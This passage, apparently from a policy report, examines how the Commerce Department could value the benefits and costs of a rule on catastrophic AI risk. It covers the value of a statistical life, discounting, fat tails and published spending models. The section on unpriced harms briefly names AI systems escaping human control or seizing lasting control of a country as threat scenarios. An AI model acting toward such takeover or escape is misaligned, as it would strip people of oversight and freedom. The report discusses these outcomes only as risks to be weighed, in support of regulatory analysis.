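| 1 million | $6.6 trillion | $14.1 trillion | $21.5 trillion |
| The US population (342 million) | $2.3 quadrillion | $4.8 quadrillion | $7.4 quadrillion |

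Agencies routinely value losses on the scale of a plane crash, or about fifty deaths. A million deaths would be valued at nearly half of what the American economy produces in a year. The total for the whole population is about 27 times the combined wealth of American households, which is roughly $180 trillion. Even the low figure is more than twelve times that wealth.

The FRONTIER Act's definition of a catastrophe treats a serious injury like a death, but transport analysts value an injury that doctors grade as "serious" at 10.5 percent of the VSL. At that rate, fifty such injuries come to about $75 million, and two events that only just meet the bill's threshold could differ about tenfold in value, depending on whether the victims were killed or seriously injured.

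Some analysts value years of life instead of lives, which makes the victims' ages matter. Kearsley divides $14.1 million by 23.1, a 40-year-old's remaining years of life expectancy discounted at 3 percent, and gets $611,000 a year. This method would change little for a disaster that killed people of all ages equally, because the average American is about 40. But if an epidemic killed a million people who had ten discounted years left on average, the loss would be $6.1 trillion instead of $14.1 trillion. EPA does not recommend the method, because studies disagree about whether older people value their safety less. Commerce could show it as a sensitivity test.

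Neither method covers the effect on survivors. A country that lost a million people in a month would also lose many of its doctors and engineers, and its hospitals might stop working. Commerce would have to estimate those losses separately.

### Why the size of the risk matters more than the size of the disaster

Wage studies measure risks of around 1 in 10,000 a year, but the risks at issue here may be much larger. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* puts the average American's chance of dying in a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or an AI disaster over the next decade at about 1 percent. At $10 million per life, removing a 1 percent risk is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than most Americans earn in a year, and $400,000 to a family of four. Some people could pay that once from savings, but hardly anyone could pay it every year.

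The VSL reflects what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death. As they spend more on safety, they have less money left and each remaining dollar matters more to them, so they will pay less for the next reduction of the same size. To illustrate how quickly willingness to pay falls, suppose a person has $2 million to spend over a lifetime and a VSL of $14.1 million, and that halving the person's wealth would make an extra dollar four times as valuable to them.

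| Risk of death removed | VSL multiplied by the risk | What the person would actually pay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $1,410 | $1,409 |
| 1 percent | $141,000 | $132,000 |
| 10 percent | $1.41 million | $827,000 |
| 100 percent | $14.1 million | $1.75 million |

*Calculated with utility u(w) = b − 1/w, where w is wealth and b is set so that the VSL is $14.1 million.*

Simple multiplication overstates the value by only 7 percent when the risk of death is 1 percent, but by a factor of eight when death is certain. The $4.8 quadrillion total repeats the error in the table's bottom row for each of 342 million people. But no AI rule would turn certain extinction into certain survival, so Commerce would never need that total on its own.

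The VSL calculation would need the change in each person's risk, which is likely to be small. The LEAP experts' forecast of a 2 percent chance that AI kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2050 implies a yearly chance of about 0.08 percent. If the rule removed 4.5 percent of that risk, as in the central example, each person's yearly chance of death would fall by at least 3.6 in a million. That is smaller than the risks in the wage studies, and at $14.1 million per life it is worth about $51 a year to each American, or some $17 billion nationally. Although the event would be the worst in history, the VSL fits a change in individual risk of this size quite well.

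According to EPA, part of the moral appeal of cost-benefit analysis is that when total benefits exceed total costs, the people who gain could in principle compensate the people who lose. Extinction raises a harder problem because no one would be left to pay or receive compensation. Compensation in advance still makes sense for small risks. For example, a developer that exposed Americans to an extra 1 in 100,000 chance of death could pay each of them $141.

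For large risks that approach fails as well, because many people would not accept a 50 percent chance of dying for any sum. Their wealth limits what they would pay to avoid the risk, but there may be no limit to what they would demand for accepting it. The value placed on the risk therefore depends on whether the public has a right to safety or has to buy it from developers. The 2003 Circular generally favors using willingness to pay, which treats the public as the buyer.

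People may also dread some kinds of death more than others. EPA lists eight features that affect how people see a risk, including whether it is voluntary, catastrophic, new and controllable, and AI would score badly on nearly all of them. But studies conflict on whether these features raise or lower what people will pay to reduce a risk, and by how much. EPA's science advisers supported adjusting only for the timing of a risk and for rising incomes, and wanted all other adjustments limited to sensitivity tests. Commerce could reasonably show the result with a doubled VSL, but it has no good evidence for doubling the VSL in its main estimate.

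### When the worst cases dominate the average

In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman published a result about climate change that he called the dismal theorem. It concerns the value of an extra dollar in a future that might turn out very badly. An extra dollar is worth more to a poor person than to a rich one, so its average value depends on how poor people might become and how likely each degree of poverty is.

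Suppose a catastrophe could cut consumption to a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on of today's level, and each halving makes an extra dollar four times as valuable. If the probabilities of those outcomes start at 1 percent and halve at each step, the first three add 0.04, 0.08 and 0.16 to the average value of an extra dollar, counting its value today as 1. The additions keep doubling, so the average has no limit. If the probabilities instead fall tenfold at each step, the additions shrink and total only about 0.07.

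A distribution has a fat tail when the probabilities of extreme outcomes fall slowly as the outcomes become more extreme. Weitzman showed that analysts with limited data can end up with a fat-tailed distribution even when the true process has a thin tail, because they cannot rule out having badly misjudged its spread. Taken literally, his result means that society should give up almost anything today to protect itself against the worst cases.

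William Nordhaus replied in 2011 that Weitzman's infinite result holds only under special assumptions. The value of an extra dollar has to rise without limit as consumption approaches zero, and people would then spend nearly everything they have to remove the tiniest chance of extinction, which nobody does. Robert Pindyck added that the infinity disappears once the analyst caps that value, and that a thin-tailed distribution can then justify more spending than a fat-tailed one. Weitzman had also proposed a cap, related to the value of a statistical life for civilisation as a whole, which made the answer finite but dependent on a number that nobody knows. He wanted analysts to admit how much their results depended on their treatment of extreme outcomes, and did not recommend unlimited spending.

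These replies seem right to me as a matter of theory, and the practical warning survives them.

In the LEAP forecasts for AI, the probability of an event falls so slowly as its death toll rises that each tenfold step up in deaths contributes about six times as many expected deaths as the step below. Only the world's population, about eight billion, limits the total. Nearly all the expected benefit of an AI rule could therefore come from the largest events, which are the least certain part of the forecast. Commerce should report the rule's benefits with and without events that kill more than a million people, so that OIRA can see how much of the total depends on them.

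### Several catastrophes at once

Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck raised a different difficulty in *Averting Catastrophes* (2015). When society faces many possible catastrophes that are very expensive to prevent, an analyst cannot judge each prevention project on its own.

Suppose society would permanently give up half its consumption to prevent either of two catastrophes, and that preventing each one costs 40 percent of consumption. Each project passes a cost-benefit test on its own. In Martin and Pindyck's model, with the same assumption about the value of an extra dollar as before, society would give up only two-thirds of its consumption to prevent both. Preventing both would cost 64 percent (40 percent, then 40 percent of what remains), which is slightly better than doing nothing but worse than preventing one and living with the risk of the other.

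The effect depends on the cost of prevention and almost vanishes when that cost is small. A rule that cost $300 million a year would take less than 0.002 percent of American consumption, so Commerce could analyse it separately from pandemics and nuclear war. The argument would matter much more for a proposal to halt AI development for a decade.

Other dangers still affect the value of preventing an AI catastrophe. If something else is likely to kill everyone within fifty years, surviving AI adds fewer years of life. The model also fits extinction less well than other disasters, because its basic version describes losses of consumption that can happen repeatedly, while extinction can happen only once.

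### American lives and foreign ones

The 2003 Circular tells agencies to focus on effects on US citizens and residents, and to report any effects abroad separately. The 2023 version gave them more room to include global effects in the main analysis. The change matters for AI because Americans make up about 4 percent of the world's population. If an epidemic killed a million people spread evenly across the world's population, about 42,000 of them would be American. At $14.1 million per death, the domestic loss would be about $590 billion and the global loss $14.1 trillion.

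Winter, Van Ardsale and Frazier (2023) supported the global approach in *LawAI's thoughts on proposed updates to U.S. federal benefit-cost analysis*, written on behalf of the Institute for Law and AI, a research organisation. They argued that pandemics and climate change need international cooperation, which works better when every country counts the effects of its actions on other countries. Americans gain if other governments count American lives in the same way.

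Critics worried about the effects of using a global total. Viscusi, in *Circular A-4 Peer Review Comments and Guidance for Future Revisions*, wanted agencies to report domestic benefits whenever they reported global ones. An American taxpayer could fairly ask to see what the rule does for Americans before seeing what it does for everyone else. Dudley (2025), in *Ensuring Durability and Objectivity in Regulatory Analysis*, went further, charging that important parts of the 2023 draft appeared "designed to steer analytical results" towards the administration's preferences.

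Under the reinstated text, Commerce could still publish the global figure on a separate line. Leaving foreign losses out of the main analysis would seldom change the result for extinction, because 342 million American deaths are already an enormous loss. It could change the result for smaller disasters, or for ones that mainly struck other countries. Some foreign losses would also harm Americans, and that harm belongs in the main analysis. For instance, a collapse of Asian manufacturing would empty American shops.

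### Discounting future deaths

A dollar today is worth more than a dollar in ten years because its owner can invest it in the meantime. The 2003 Circular's 3 percent rate reflects what savers have earned on long-term government bonds after inflation. The 7 percent rate reflects the pre-tax return on private investment, which a rule's costs may displace. An amount *B* received in *t* years has a present value of *B* ÷ (1 + *r*)^*t* at a discount rate of *r*.

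| Years until the loss | 1% | 2% (2023 version) | 3% | 7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91% | 82% | 74% | 51% |
| 30 | 74% | 55% | 41% | 13% |
| 100 | 37% | 14% | 5% | 0.1% |

*Share of its value that a future loss keeps today.*

At a 7 percent discount rate, a million deaths a century from now count for about as much as 1,150 deaths today. The effect is much smaller over ten years, and rising incomes offset part of it. Kearsley assumes that the VSL grows by 1.117 percent a year with real earnings. On that assumption, a death ten years from now counts for about 83 percent as much as a death today at a 3 percent rate, and 57 percent as much at 7 percent. Much of the forecast risk from AI falls within the next few decades, so discounting weakens the case for an AI rule less than the case for many climate rules.

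Economists disagree about whether market data can determine the discount rate. Broughel (2023) argues that taking the 3 percent rate from market data made the ethical question of how much the future should count look like a scientific one. Others objected to the 2023 draft's reliance on a single rate of 1.7 percent, which OMB later rounded up to 2. *Ignored Peer Consensus on A-4* (Blomquist 2024) quotes several of the draft's peer reviewers, including Joseph Aldy, who found a lower rate reasonable but wanted several rates to convey the uncertainty, and Cary Coglianese, who warned that a single rate would give a false sense of precision. The return to the 2003 text restores a range of rates, though a higher one.

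The 2003 Circular also notes that comparing costs and benefits across generations raises special ethical questions. People alive today cannot ask those not yet born what they would accept. When a rule has important effects on future generations, the agency may add a sensitivity test with a positive discount rate below 3 percent.

Viscusi, in *Rational Discounting for Regulatory Analysis*, criticizes OMB for allowing this, because special rates for future generations lead to inconsistent decisions. Suppose an agency discounts benefits at 3 percent if they arrive within 30 years and at 1 percent if they arrive later. A dollar of benefit in year 29 is then worth 42 cents today, but a dollar in year 31 is worth 73 cents. The agency could therefore raise the present value of the benefit by postponing the protection for two years.

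A gradually declining rate avoids that jump, and there is a good argument for using one. If the right rate is equally likely to be 1 or 7 percent, the analyst should average the present values rather than the rates. The averaged value corresponds to a rate of about 3.5 percent over ten years but only about 1.7 percent over a century, because the 7 percent case contributes almost nothing by then. Commerce could use this reasoning to justify a low-rate sensitivity test without claiming that future people deserve special treatment.

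### People who would never be born

A disaster that killed a million people would leave later generations poorer or less safe, and few people would object to counting that harm. Extinction is different because the later generations would never exist. In 1984, the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a war that kills 99 percent of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. Most people think the bigger difference is between peace and the first war, but Parfit thought it was between the two wars, because only the second would prevent all future human history.

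People who think an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for a particular person will reject Parfit's view, since people who never exist lose nothing. The VSL cannot settle the dispute because it is based on what people would pay, and the unborn cannot pay. But many people alive today care whether humanity continues, and Commerce could count what they would pay for it to continue, as it would count any other preference.

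Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should not base policy on the premise that it would be an overwhelming loss if future generations never existed. They say many voters reject that premise, and that policy built on it would impose extreme costs on the living for tiny reductions in risk. If a trillion people might live in the future and each life is valued at $14.1 million without discounting, such a policy would indeed justify spending $14 billion to cut the chance of extinction by one in a billion. Shulman and Thornley conclude that the potential deaths of people now alive are enough to justify much more prevention.

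Winter and colleagues wanted OMB to go considerably further. They proposed that it should:

- require agencies to consider long-run effects, perhaps over a minimum period, and count catastrophic and existential threats as "important" and "likely" effects even at very low probabilities;
- include future generations as a group when agencies analyse who gains and who loses;
- give agencies more guidance on irreversible outcomes and on uncertainty about their models;
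- set the discount rate at zero for irreversible harm, in a narrow set of cases;
- treat any rule that might raise or lower catastrophic risk as significant enough for full review.

One argument for a zero discount rate is that discounting assumes people can invest a resource now and have more of it later, but no investment can bring back an extinct species or a dead civilisation.

But if each future year of human life has the same value, a zero discount rate makes the total value of the future unlimited unless the analyst assumes a date for humanity's end. The result then depends almost entirely on that date. By comparison, the whole future is worth about 14 times one year's value at a 7 percent rate, 33 times at 3 percent and 100 times at 1 percent.

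A zero rate can also justify endless delay, a problem Winter and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. Money invested at 3 percent roughly doubles in 24 years, so a fund that could save one life today could save two lives then. If lives in both years count equally, waiting always looks better. This is a strong objection to a zero rate for ordinary safety programmes, but a much weaker one for extinction, because there may be nobody left to save after 24 years.

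The institute's praise for British practice is less convincing. The UK Treasury includes in its discount rate the chance that a catastrophe wipes out the returns from a policy. This raises the rate and so makes future benefits count for less, yet Winter and colleagues see it as suitable caution. Using such a rate for an AI rule would also be circular, because the rule aims to reduce the risk that the rate includes.

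The proposal for full review could also backfire. It would protect the public from rules that make a catastrophe more likely, but it would also delay rules that make one less likely. A small, cheap safety rule might then need an analysis that costs more than the rule itself.

The 2023 draft had a footnote that encouraged agencies to consider the costs of catastrophic risks for future generations. The 2003 text has no equivalent, so Commerce's analysis would be easiest to defend if it left people who would never be born out of its main total and described their loss separately. Opponents could easily object to including them, and protecting the lives of present Americans is already a large benefit.

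### Harms without a price

Some of the outcomes that worry AI researchers might kill nobody. AI systems, or a small group of people using them, could take lasting control of a country while leaving its population alive and even prosperous. Multiplying deaths by the VSL would give a loss of zero. Under the FRONTIER Act, such an event would be a catastrophe only if it also crossed the bill's threshold for casualties or property damage. Commerce could list preventing such a takeover only as an additional benefit.

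Economists sometimes use surveys to put a money value on such harms. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989, researchers asked American households what they would pay to prevent another spill like it. The median answer was about $31, or $2.8 billion nationally. But answers to these surveys often barely change with the size of the harm. In one experiment, people offered an average of $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. A survey with that weakness could not measure how much worse people think a permanent dictatorship is than a ten-year one.

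The 2003 Circular recognises protecting privacy, increasing personal freedom and promoting "other democratic aspirations" as possible reasons for a rule. For effects that an agency cannot quantify, it asks for a summary table that highlights the most important ones, taking into account how certain, how large and how reversible they are. A lasting loss of human control would rank low for certainty and very high for size and irreversibility. Commerce's table might look like this:

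| Unpriced harm | What Commerce could report |
|---|---|
| Lasting loss of human control | Expert probabilities, and the provisions of the rule that would lower them |
| Lasting loss of political freedom | The number of people affected, for how long, and the chance of recovery |
| Collapse of institutions after mass death | Years to recovery, with lost output in dollars where evidence allows |
| Loss of future generations | Births prevented, currently about 3.6 million a year in the United States |

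Readers may treat a benefit with no dollar figure as worth nothing. In 2026 EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of some air pollution rules, citing uncertainty. Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* (2026) rebuts the agency's reasons point by point and argues that regulatory analysis has always involved uncertainty. If uncertainty can keep well-studied deaths from air pollution out of the dollar total, OIRA could easily exclude deaths from AI too.

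Commerce should therefore put a value on the deaths it can estimate, even if the range is very wide, and reserve the table for harms that no defensible method can price. It would also have to avoid counting the same harm twice. An extinction caused by AI systems that escaped human control would already appear among the deaths, so the entry for loss of control should cover only the futures in which people survive.

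## Published cost-benefit arguments for spending on AI risk

Several economists and philosophers have used the value of a statistical life to estimate how much society should spend on preventing extinction. They generally find that it should spend far more than it does. Citing their work could save Commerce a lot of time, but Commerce would still have to show what its own rule would achieve and what it would cost, because a regulatory impact analysis evaluates a specific rule rather than the size of a budget.

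An early example is *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004) by Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge. Posner put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion, which he considered very conservative, and applied it to a physics experiment that a few people feared might destroy the Earth. If the yearly chance of that is 1 in 10 million, a number he picked for illustration, the expected loss is $60 million a year, enough to matter next to the experiment's benefits. He also ran the calculation backwards, dividing what a government spends on preventing a disaster by the size of the loss to estimate roughly how likely the government must think the disaster is.

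### A model of how much to spend

The best-known recent work is *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* by the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025). It starts with a comparison to Covid-19. The United States gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response to a disease that killed about 0.3 percent of people. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large, so similar spending might be worthwhile. Jones builds a model rather than relying on this comparison, partly because nobody knows whether 4 percent was the right amount for Covid.

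In the model, a typical person has an income *y* and spends *x* of it on reducing the risk, which leaves *c* = *y* − *x* to consume. At the end of a period of perhaps ten years, everyone dies with probability δ(*x*), which falls as spending rises. The person chooses *x* to make this sum as large as possible:

*u*(*c*) + (1 − δ(*x*)) × β*V*

Here *u*(*c*) is the satisfaction from consuming *c*, *V* is the satisfaction from the rest of the person's life, and β discounts *V* because it comes later. At the best level of spending, the last dollar buys as much expected future life as it costs in present consumption. Rearranging that condition gives:

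*s* ÷ (1 − *s*) = η × δ × *v*

Jones calculates *s*, the share of income spent on safety, by multiplying the effectiveness of spending, the risk, and the value of the person's remaining life. Effectiveness, η, is the percentage fall in the risk when spending rises by 1 percent. The value of remaining life, *v*, is measured in years of consumption and is about 180, given a VSL of $10 million and consumption of $56,000 a year. Jones takes 0.01 as a cautious figure for η and 1 percent for the risk, so *s* is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8 percent.

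That shortcut treats η as fixed, although it changes with the amount spent. The full model therefore adds a curve relating risk to spending. With no spending, the chance of extinction is 1 percent, and unlimited spending could halve it. Spending one year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk, bringing the total down to 0.75 percent, and each further year's GDP would halve the removable risk that remains.

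On these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, or about 1.6 years' GDP in total. For the United States, the annual amount is almost $5 trillion. This spending reduces the risk to 0.67 percent. The table lists some of the results when one assumption changes.

| Assumption | Best yearly spending, share of GDP | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
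| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Spending can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| VSL of $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with random inputs. The initial risk ranged from 0 to 2 percent, the share of that risk that spending could remove from 0 to 100 percent, the share of removable risk that spending a year's GDP would remove from 0 to 99 percent, the value of a statistical life from $5 million to $15 million, and the period from 5 to 20 years. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent of GDP in 65.1 percent of the simulations and zero in 33.1 percent. Raising the maximum initial risk to 10 percent increased the average to 20.7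 percent of GDP.

The simulations are similar in form to the uncertainty analysis that the Circular requires for the largest rules. But they give every value within each range the same probability, and the ranges for effectiveness are not based on data about AI safety work. They therefore show how the result varies with the assumptions, but they don't make any of the assumptions more credible.

### When the best answer is zero

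In the model, optimal spending is zero when the first dollar would bring less than a dollar of benefit. Jones approximates this condition as ξ × *T* × *W* < 1. The effectiveness term ξ is the share of removable risk that a year's GDP would remove, and *T* is the number of years. *W* is what people would pay to eliminate all the removable risk, measured in years of income.

At the baseline, *W* is 0.6. A person's remaining life ten years from now is worth about 120 years of consumption, so half of a 1 percent risk of losing it is worth 0.6 of a year. The product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so spending is worthwhile. If the initial risk is 0.1 percent, the product is only 0.3, and the best amount to spend is zero. The best amount is also zero if spending is five times less effective than at the baseline.

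Published forecasts fall on both sides of the model's cutoff, which is a risk of about 0.24 percent in the exact version. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' forecasts for 2030 were above the cutoff and the superforecasters' were far below it. Under the model, a government that believed the superforecasters should therefore spend nothing.

A more basic problem is that the recommended spending in the baseline is more than one and a half times annual GDP, but the reduction in risk is worth less than a third of its cost. Spending one year's GDP, about $86,000 per American, cuts each person's risk of death by 0.25 percentage points in the baseline. At a VSL of $10 million, that reduction is worth $25,000 per person.

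The model seems to use inconsistent units of time. Its reduction in risk is based on ten years of spending, but only one year's lost consumption is weighed against the benefit. Entering the cost that way in the published equation reproduces the 15.8 percent, as well as the published results for periods of 5 and 20 years. Jones used the same figures in conference slides in August 2025.

Counting the cost of all ten years changes the answer as much as dividing the risk by ten. The 8.3 percent of GDP that Jones recommends for a risk of 0.5 percent is then the right amount for a risk of 5 percent. The best amount is zero at the baseline risk of 1 percent and stays there until the risk reaches about 2.4 percent. Zero would be the best amount in about 85 percent of the simulations, according to a rough calculation with the same input ranges.

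Society may still be spending too little. DT Next's *Future-proofing*, a syndicated New York Times column, cites an estimate that the world spends a little over $100 million a year on existential risk from AI. The estimate comes from grant databases, so it probably leaves out most of what AI companies spend on their own safety research. Even so, the first few billion dollars could well be far more effective than Jones's curve assumes. A $1 billion programme that cut the risk of extinction by 0.001 percentage points would save 3,400 American lives in expectation, worth $34 billion.

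According to Gilson (2026), who interviewed Jones for Stanford's business school, Jones thinks the right amount of spending is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". That claim is much easier to defend than the 15.8 percent figure. Commerce could cite it as background but shouldn't cite the percentages, because a hostile commenter could find the units problem with simple arithmetic.

### A $400 billion package

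Shulman and Thornley use a simpler method, closer to what agencies do. They list measures the US government could take over a decade against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters, and ask whether the whole package would pass a cost-benefit test. They count only global catastrophes, which they define as events that kill at least five billion people.

The package would cost less than $400 billion, and its itemised total is $319.6 billion. Nearly 94 percent of that is for measures against biological threats, such as prototype vaccines, better protective equipment and a network to look for new pathogens in wastewater. Measures against nuclear war would cost up to $10 billion, and research on AI safety and governance would cost up to another $10 billion.

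They assume that the package would lower the chance of a global catastrophe during the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. The rest is arithmetic:

- Five billion deaths among fewer than nine billion people would give each American at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying. A cut of 0.1 points in the risk of catastrophe therefore cuts each person's risk of death by about 0.055 points.
- Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 expected lives.
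- At $7 million a life, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range for 2021, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- If the whole benefit arrives after ten years, discounting it at 7 percent a year leaves $646 billion.

That still exceeds the $400 billion cost. The valuation is conservative at almost every step, since it uses a low VSL and the higher of OIRA's two discount rates, and counts only American lives. With the department's central VSL of $11.8 million, a 3 percent discount rate and a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, which Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

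The figure of 0.1 percentage points is Shulman and Thornley's judgement. To make it plausible, they ask readers to imagine a large set of worlds that differ in whatever we are uncertain about, and claim that the package would prevent a global catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. This explains what the number means but gives a sceptic no reason to accept it, and they say that a full defence would need more detail than they have room for.

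The evidence is better for the pandemic measures than for spending on AI risk. Covid-19 cost the United States roughly $16 trillion, and a pandemic that bad has come about once a century. Cutting the yearly chance from 1 percent to 0.8 percent would be worth $32 billion a year, which is more than the pandemic measures cost. OIRA would recognise this kind of argument because it starts from an event that has happened, and there is no equivalent event for AI.

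AI spending is also such a small part of the package that the package might still pass a cost-benefit test if that spending achieved nothing. Commerce therefore couldn't use the overall result to justify an AI rule. It also couldn't easily work out AI's share of the 0.1 points, because the measures overlap, as safeguards on AI models do. For example, a rule on developers would prevent less harm if Congress had already paid for good safety research.

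The two works also differ on how much a given amount of spending reduces risk. Shulman and Thornley assume that $400 billion, about 1.3 percent of a year's GDP, lowers risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. On Jones's curve, the same sum lowers it by about 0.0045 points. Shulman and Thornley cover more dangers than Jones does, which might account for some of the difference, but a more than twentyfold gap mostly shows how little anyone knows about how effective such spending would be.

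### Objections from other economists

In *Existential AI risk*, a published comment on Jones's paper, Chevalier (2025) compares AI with asteroids, which could also kill everybody. She estimates that the United States has spent at most $3 billion on learning to deflect asteroids, and guesses that this halved the risk. Over ten years, that lowers the chance of an asteroid wiping out the US population by 0.0012 percentage points, which prevents about 4,000 expected deaths. The cost is therefore about $0.75 million per life saved, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones uses as the value of a life ten years from now.

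Chevalier's figure probably understates what the government was willing to pay, because it includes asteroids that would destroy one city but counts each strike on American soil as if it killed all 340 million Americans. Excluding those smaller asteroids raises the figure to about $1.2 million, which is still very low.

She suggests that people may see extinction as less bad than the sum of the individual deaths, or may find tiny probabilities hard to judge. The second explanation seems likelier to me, because 60 percent of Americans surveyed in 2023 wanted asteroid defence to be NASA's top priority. Either way, the Circular's measure is what people would pay for safety, and a congressional budget is a poor guide to that. Opponents of an AI rule might cite the $0.75 million figure, but Commerce would have good reason to keep the standard VSL.

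Chevalier's point about other countries is harder to answer. When one country spends money to prevent extinction, most of the benefit goes to people in other countries, so each government has a reason to let the others pay.

Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York raised an objection more relevant to regulation in his slides *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* He questions whether safety spending and the pace of AI development are separate choices. In Jones's model, companies develop AI regardless, and society decides only how much to pay for protection. But most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how companies develop AI.

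Gans, in *I think we will be ok*, goes further and argues that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligent AI is to slow progress dramatically, and that this won't happen because AI is worth too much. The first claim is too strong if it covers misuse, because monitoring accounts and screening DNA orders can reduce the danger from bioterrorism without slowing AI much. There is much less evidence that anything short of a slowdown would work against loss of control.

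### Newer models

A few recent papers put the benefits of AI, or the behaviour of AI companies, into the calculation. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, which they revised in April 2026, ask how large a risk of immediate extinction society should accept in return for much faster growth. If AI raises growth to 30 percent a year and the discount rate is 3 percent, their answer is either 45 percent or 0.28 percent. (Their text gives the smaller figure as 0.0028 percent, but the table behind it lists a probability of 0.0028.)

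The difference comes from risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. It is 1 in the first case and 1.5 in the second, and Growiec and Prettner prefer values above 1. But in their model, changing risk aversion also changes the value of life. Their tables imply that a year of life is worth about 11 years' consumption when risk aversion is 1 and about 430 when it is 1.5. HHS's figure of $611,000 implies a value close to 11, so an agency that has to use a standard VSL couldn't adopt the stricter answer.

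*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) models a regulator who wants to promise both a cap on the monthly risk of catastrophe and a delay of no more than a year for any advance. The developer divides its computing power between serving customers, building stronger models and safety research. In the paper's main scenario, the risk stays under the cap only if safety research makes the final model 57 times less dangerous. At the productivity the paper assumes, which nobody has measured, that takes at least 17 months even if the developer devotes all its computing power to safety research. The deadline allows 30 months in total, so the regulator can't keep both promises if safety research is less than about 57 percent as productive as assumed.

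In a companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) finds that moving computing power from customers to safety research early on could cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent. Customers would give up 11.5 percent of the services they would otherwise receive over about 18 months. If the initial risk is 25 percent instead, it falls to 14 percent. The 75 percent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, so these results are useful mainly for comparing policies. They also estimate the effects of a rule on how developers use their computing power, which the FRONTIER Act wouldn't impose.

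Extra money might not go to safety. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that choose how to split their resources between speed and safety. Giving each company more resources always brings powerful AI sooner, but it can raise or lower the risk depending on the size of the market. In Jones's model, by contrast, more spending always lowers the risk because nobody can respond by racing.

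### From a budget to a rule

*Dark Speculation* (2025) notes that if governments regulate AI, they will need a cost-benefit analysis of the regulation as well as one of AI deployment. The published arguments for spending on AI risk supply some parts of such an analysis.

| Input | Published figure | What Commerce would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a life | $7 million to $11.8 million | Use a current federal figure |
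| Discount rate | 3% and 7% | Use both, as the Circular requires |
| American deaths in an event of a given size | 5 in 9 Americans if five billion people die | Repeat the arithmetic for each size of event |
| Risk without the policy | 1% over ten years | Replace it with dated forecasts for the chosen baseline |
| Effect of the policy | 0.1 points, or half the removable risk for a year's GDP | Replace it with evidence on audits, verification and safeguards |
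| Cost | $400 billion, or a share of GDP | Replace it with the rule's compliance costs |
| Benefits of AI that the policy delays | Mostly left out | Estimate them |

Commerce could most safely cite the published work for how it values lives. It could also follow Shulman and Thornley in pointing to rules that counted what people would pay to help others. For a 2010 rule on access to buildings, the Justice Department noted that people who don't use wheelchairs might pay to make buildings accessible to people who do, and that even a few cents each would justify the cost. If Americans would pay an average of $5 a year to improve humanity's chances in the long run, that would add $1.65 billion a year to the benefits. The $5 is hypothetical, so Commerce would need a survey before using such a figure.

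The policy's effect is the hardest input to replace. Jones assumes that more spending buys more safety, but a rule's effect depends on what it makes developers do. Two rules that each cost $300 million a year could have very different effects if one required serious testing and the other required paperwork.

The method carries over fairly well to a rough example. Shulman and Thornley use Toby Ord's estimate of a 10 percent risk from AI over a century, which is about 1.05 percent a decade. In the earlier illustration, the FRONTIER Act regulations removed 4.5 percent of the risk in the central case and 0.3 percent in the low case. Those reductions are about 0.047 and 0.003 percentage points a decade, worth roughly $305 billion and $20 billion by the method that gave $646 billion for 0.1 points. A rule that cost developers $300 million a year would have a present cost of about $2.1 billion over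 the decade at a 7 percent discount rate, so its benefits would far exceed its costs in both cases.

The rule would not pass a cost-benefit test under every forecast. The 2022 superforecasters gave a 0.73 percent chance that AI would kill a tenth of humanity by 2050, or about 0.26 percent a decade. If exactly a tenth of Americans died in such an event, the rule's benefits in the low case would be about $0.9 billion, less than half its cost. Commerce would still have to defend its choice of forecasters, even if its other assumptions were cautious.

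Lost benefits from AI could matter even more. Jones assumes that future income is the same however much society spends on safety. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that very cautious regulation could deprive people of new products and cures for diseases, but they don't include such losses in the cost of their package. Leaving them out is reasonable for a package made up mostly of research and public health measures, but a rule on frontier developers could slow the technology. If it reduced GDP by 0.1 percent, the loss would be about $31 billion a year, with a present value over ten years of roughly $220 billion at a 7 percent discount rate. That would cancel more than two-thirds of the $305 billion benefit in the central case and far exceed the $20 billion benefit in the low case.

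## What the rule would cost

Developers would pay for the staff, tests, audits and security that a Commerce rule required. If the rule also delayed a model's release, customers would have to wait to use it. If it slowed AI as a whole, any growth or medical progress that AI brings would come later. Compliance costs are the easiest of these to estimate and almost certainly the smallest. Commerce would also face a separate test under Executive Order 14192, which limits the cost of new rules regardless of their benefits.

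### Staff, tests, audits and security

The Commerce Department has estimated the burden of an AI rule before. In September 2024 it proposed that companies report every quarter on training runs above 10²⁶ operations and on very large computing clusters. They would have had 30 days to answer the department's questions about their models, safety tests and security. The notice in the Federal Register (2024) estimated that the rule would cover between zero and 15 companies and take them a combined 5,000 hours a year. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal in January 2025.

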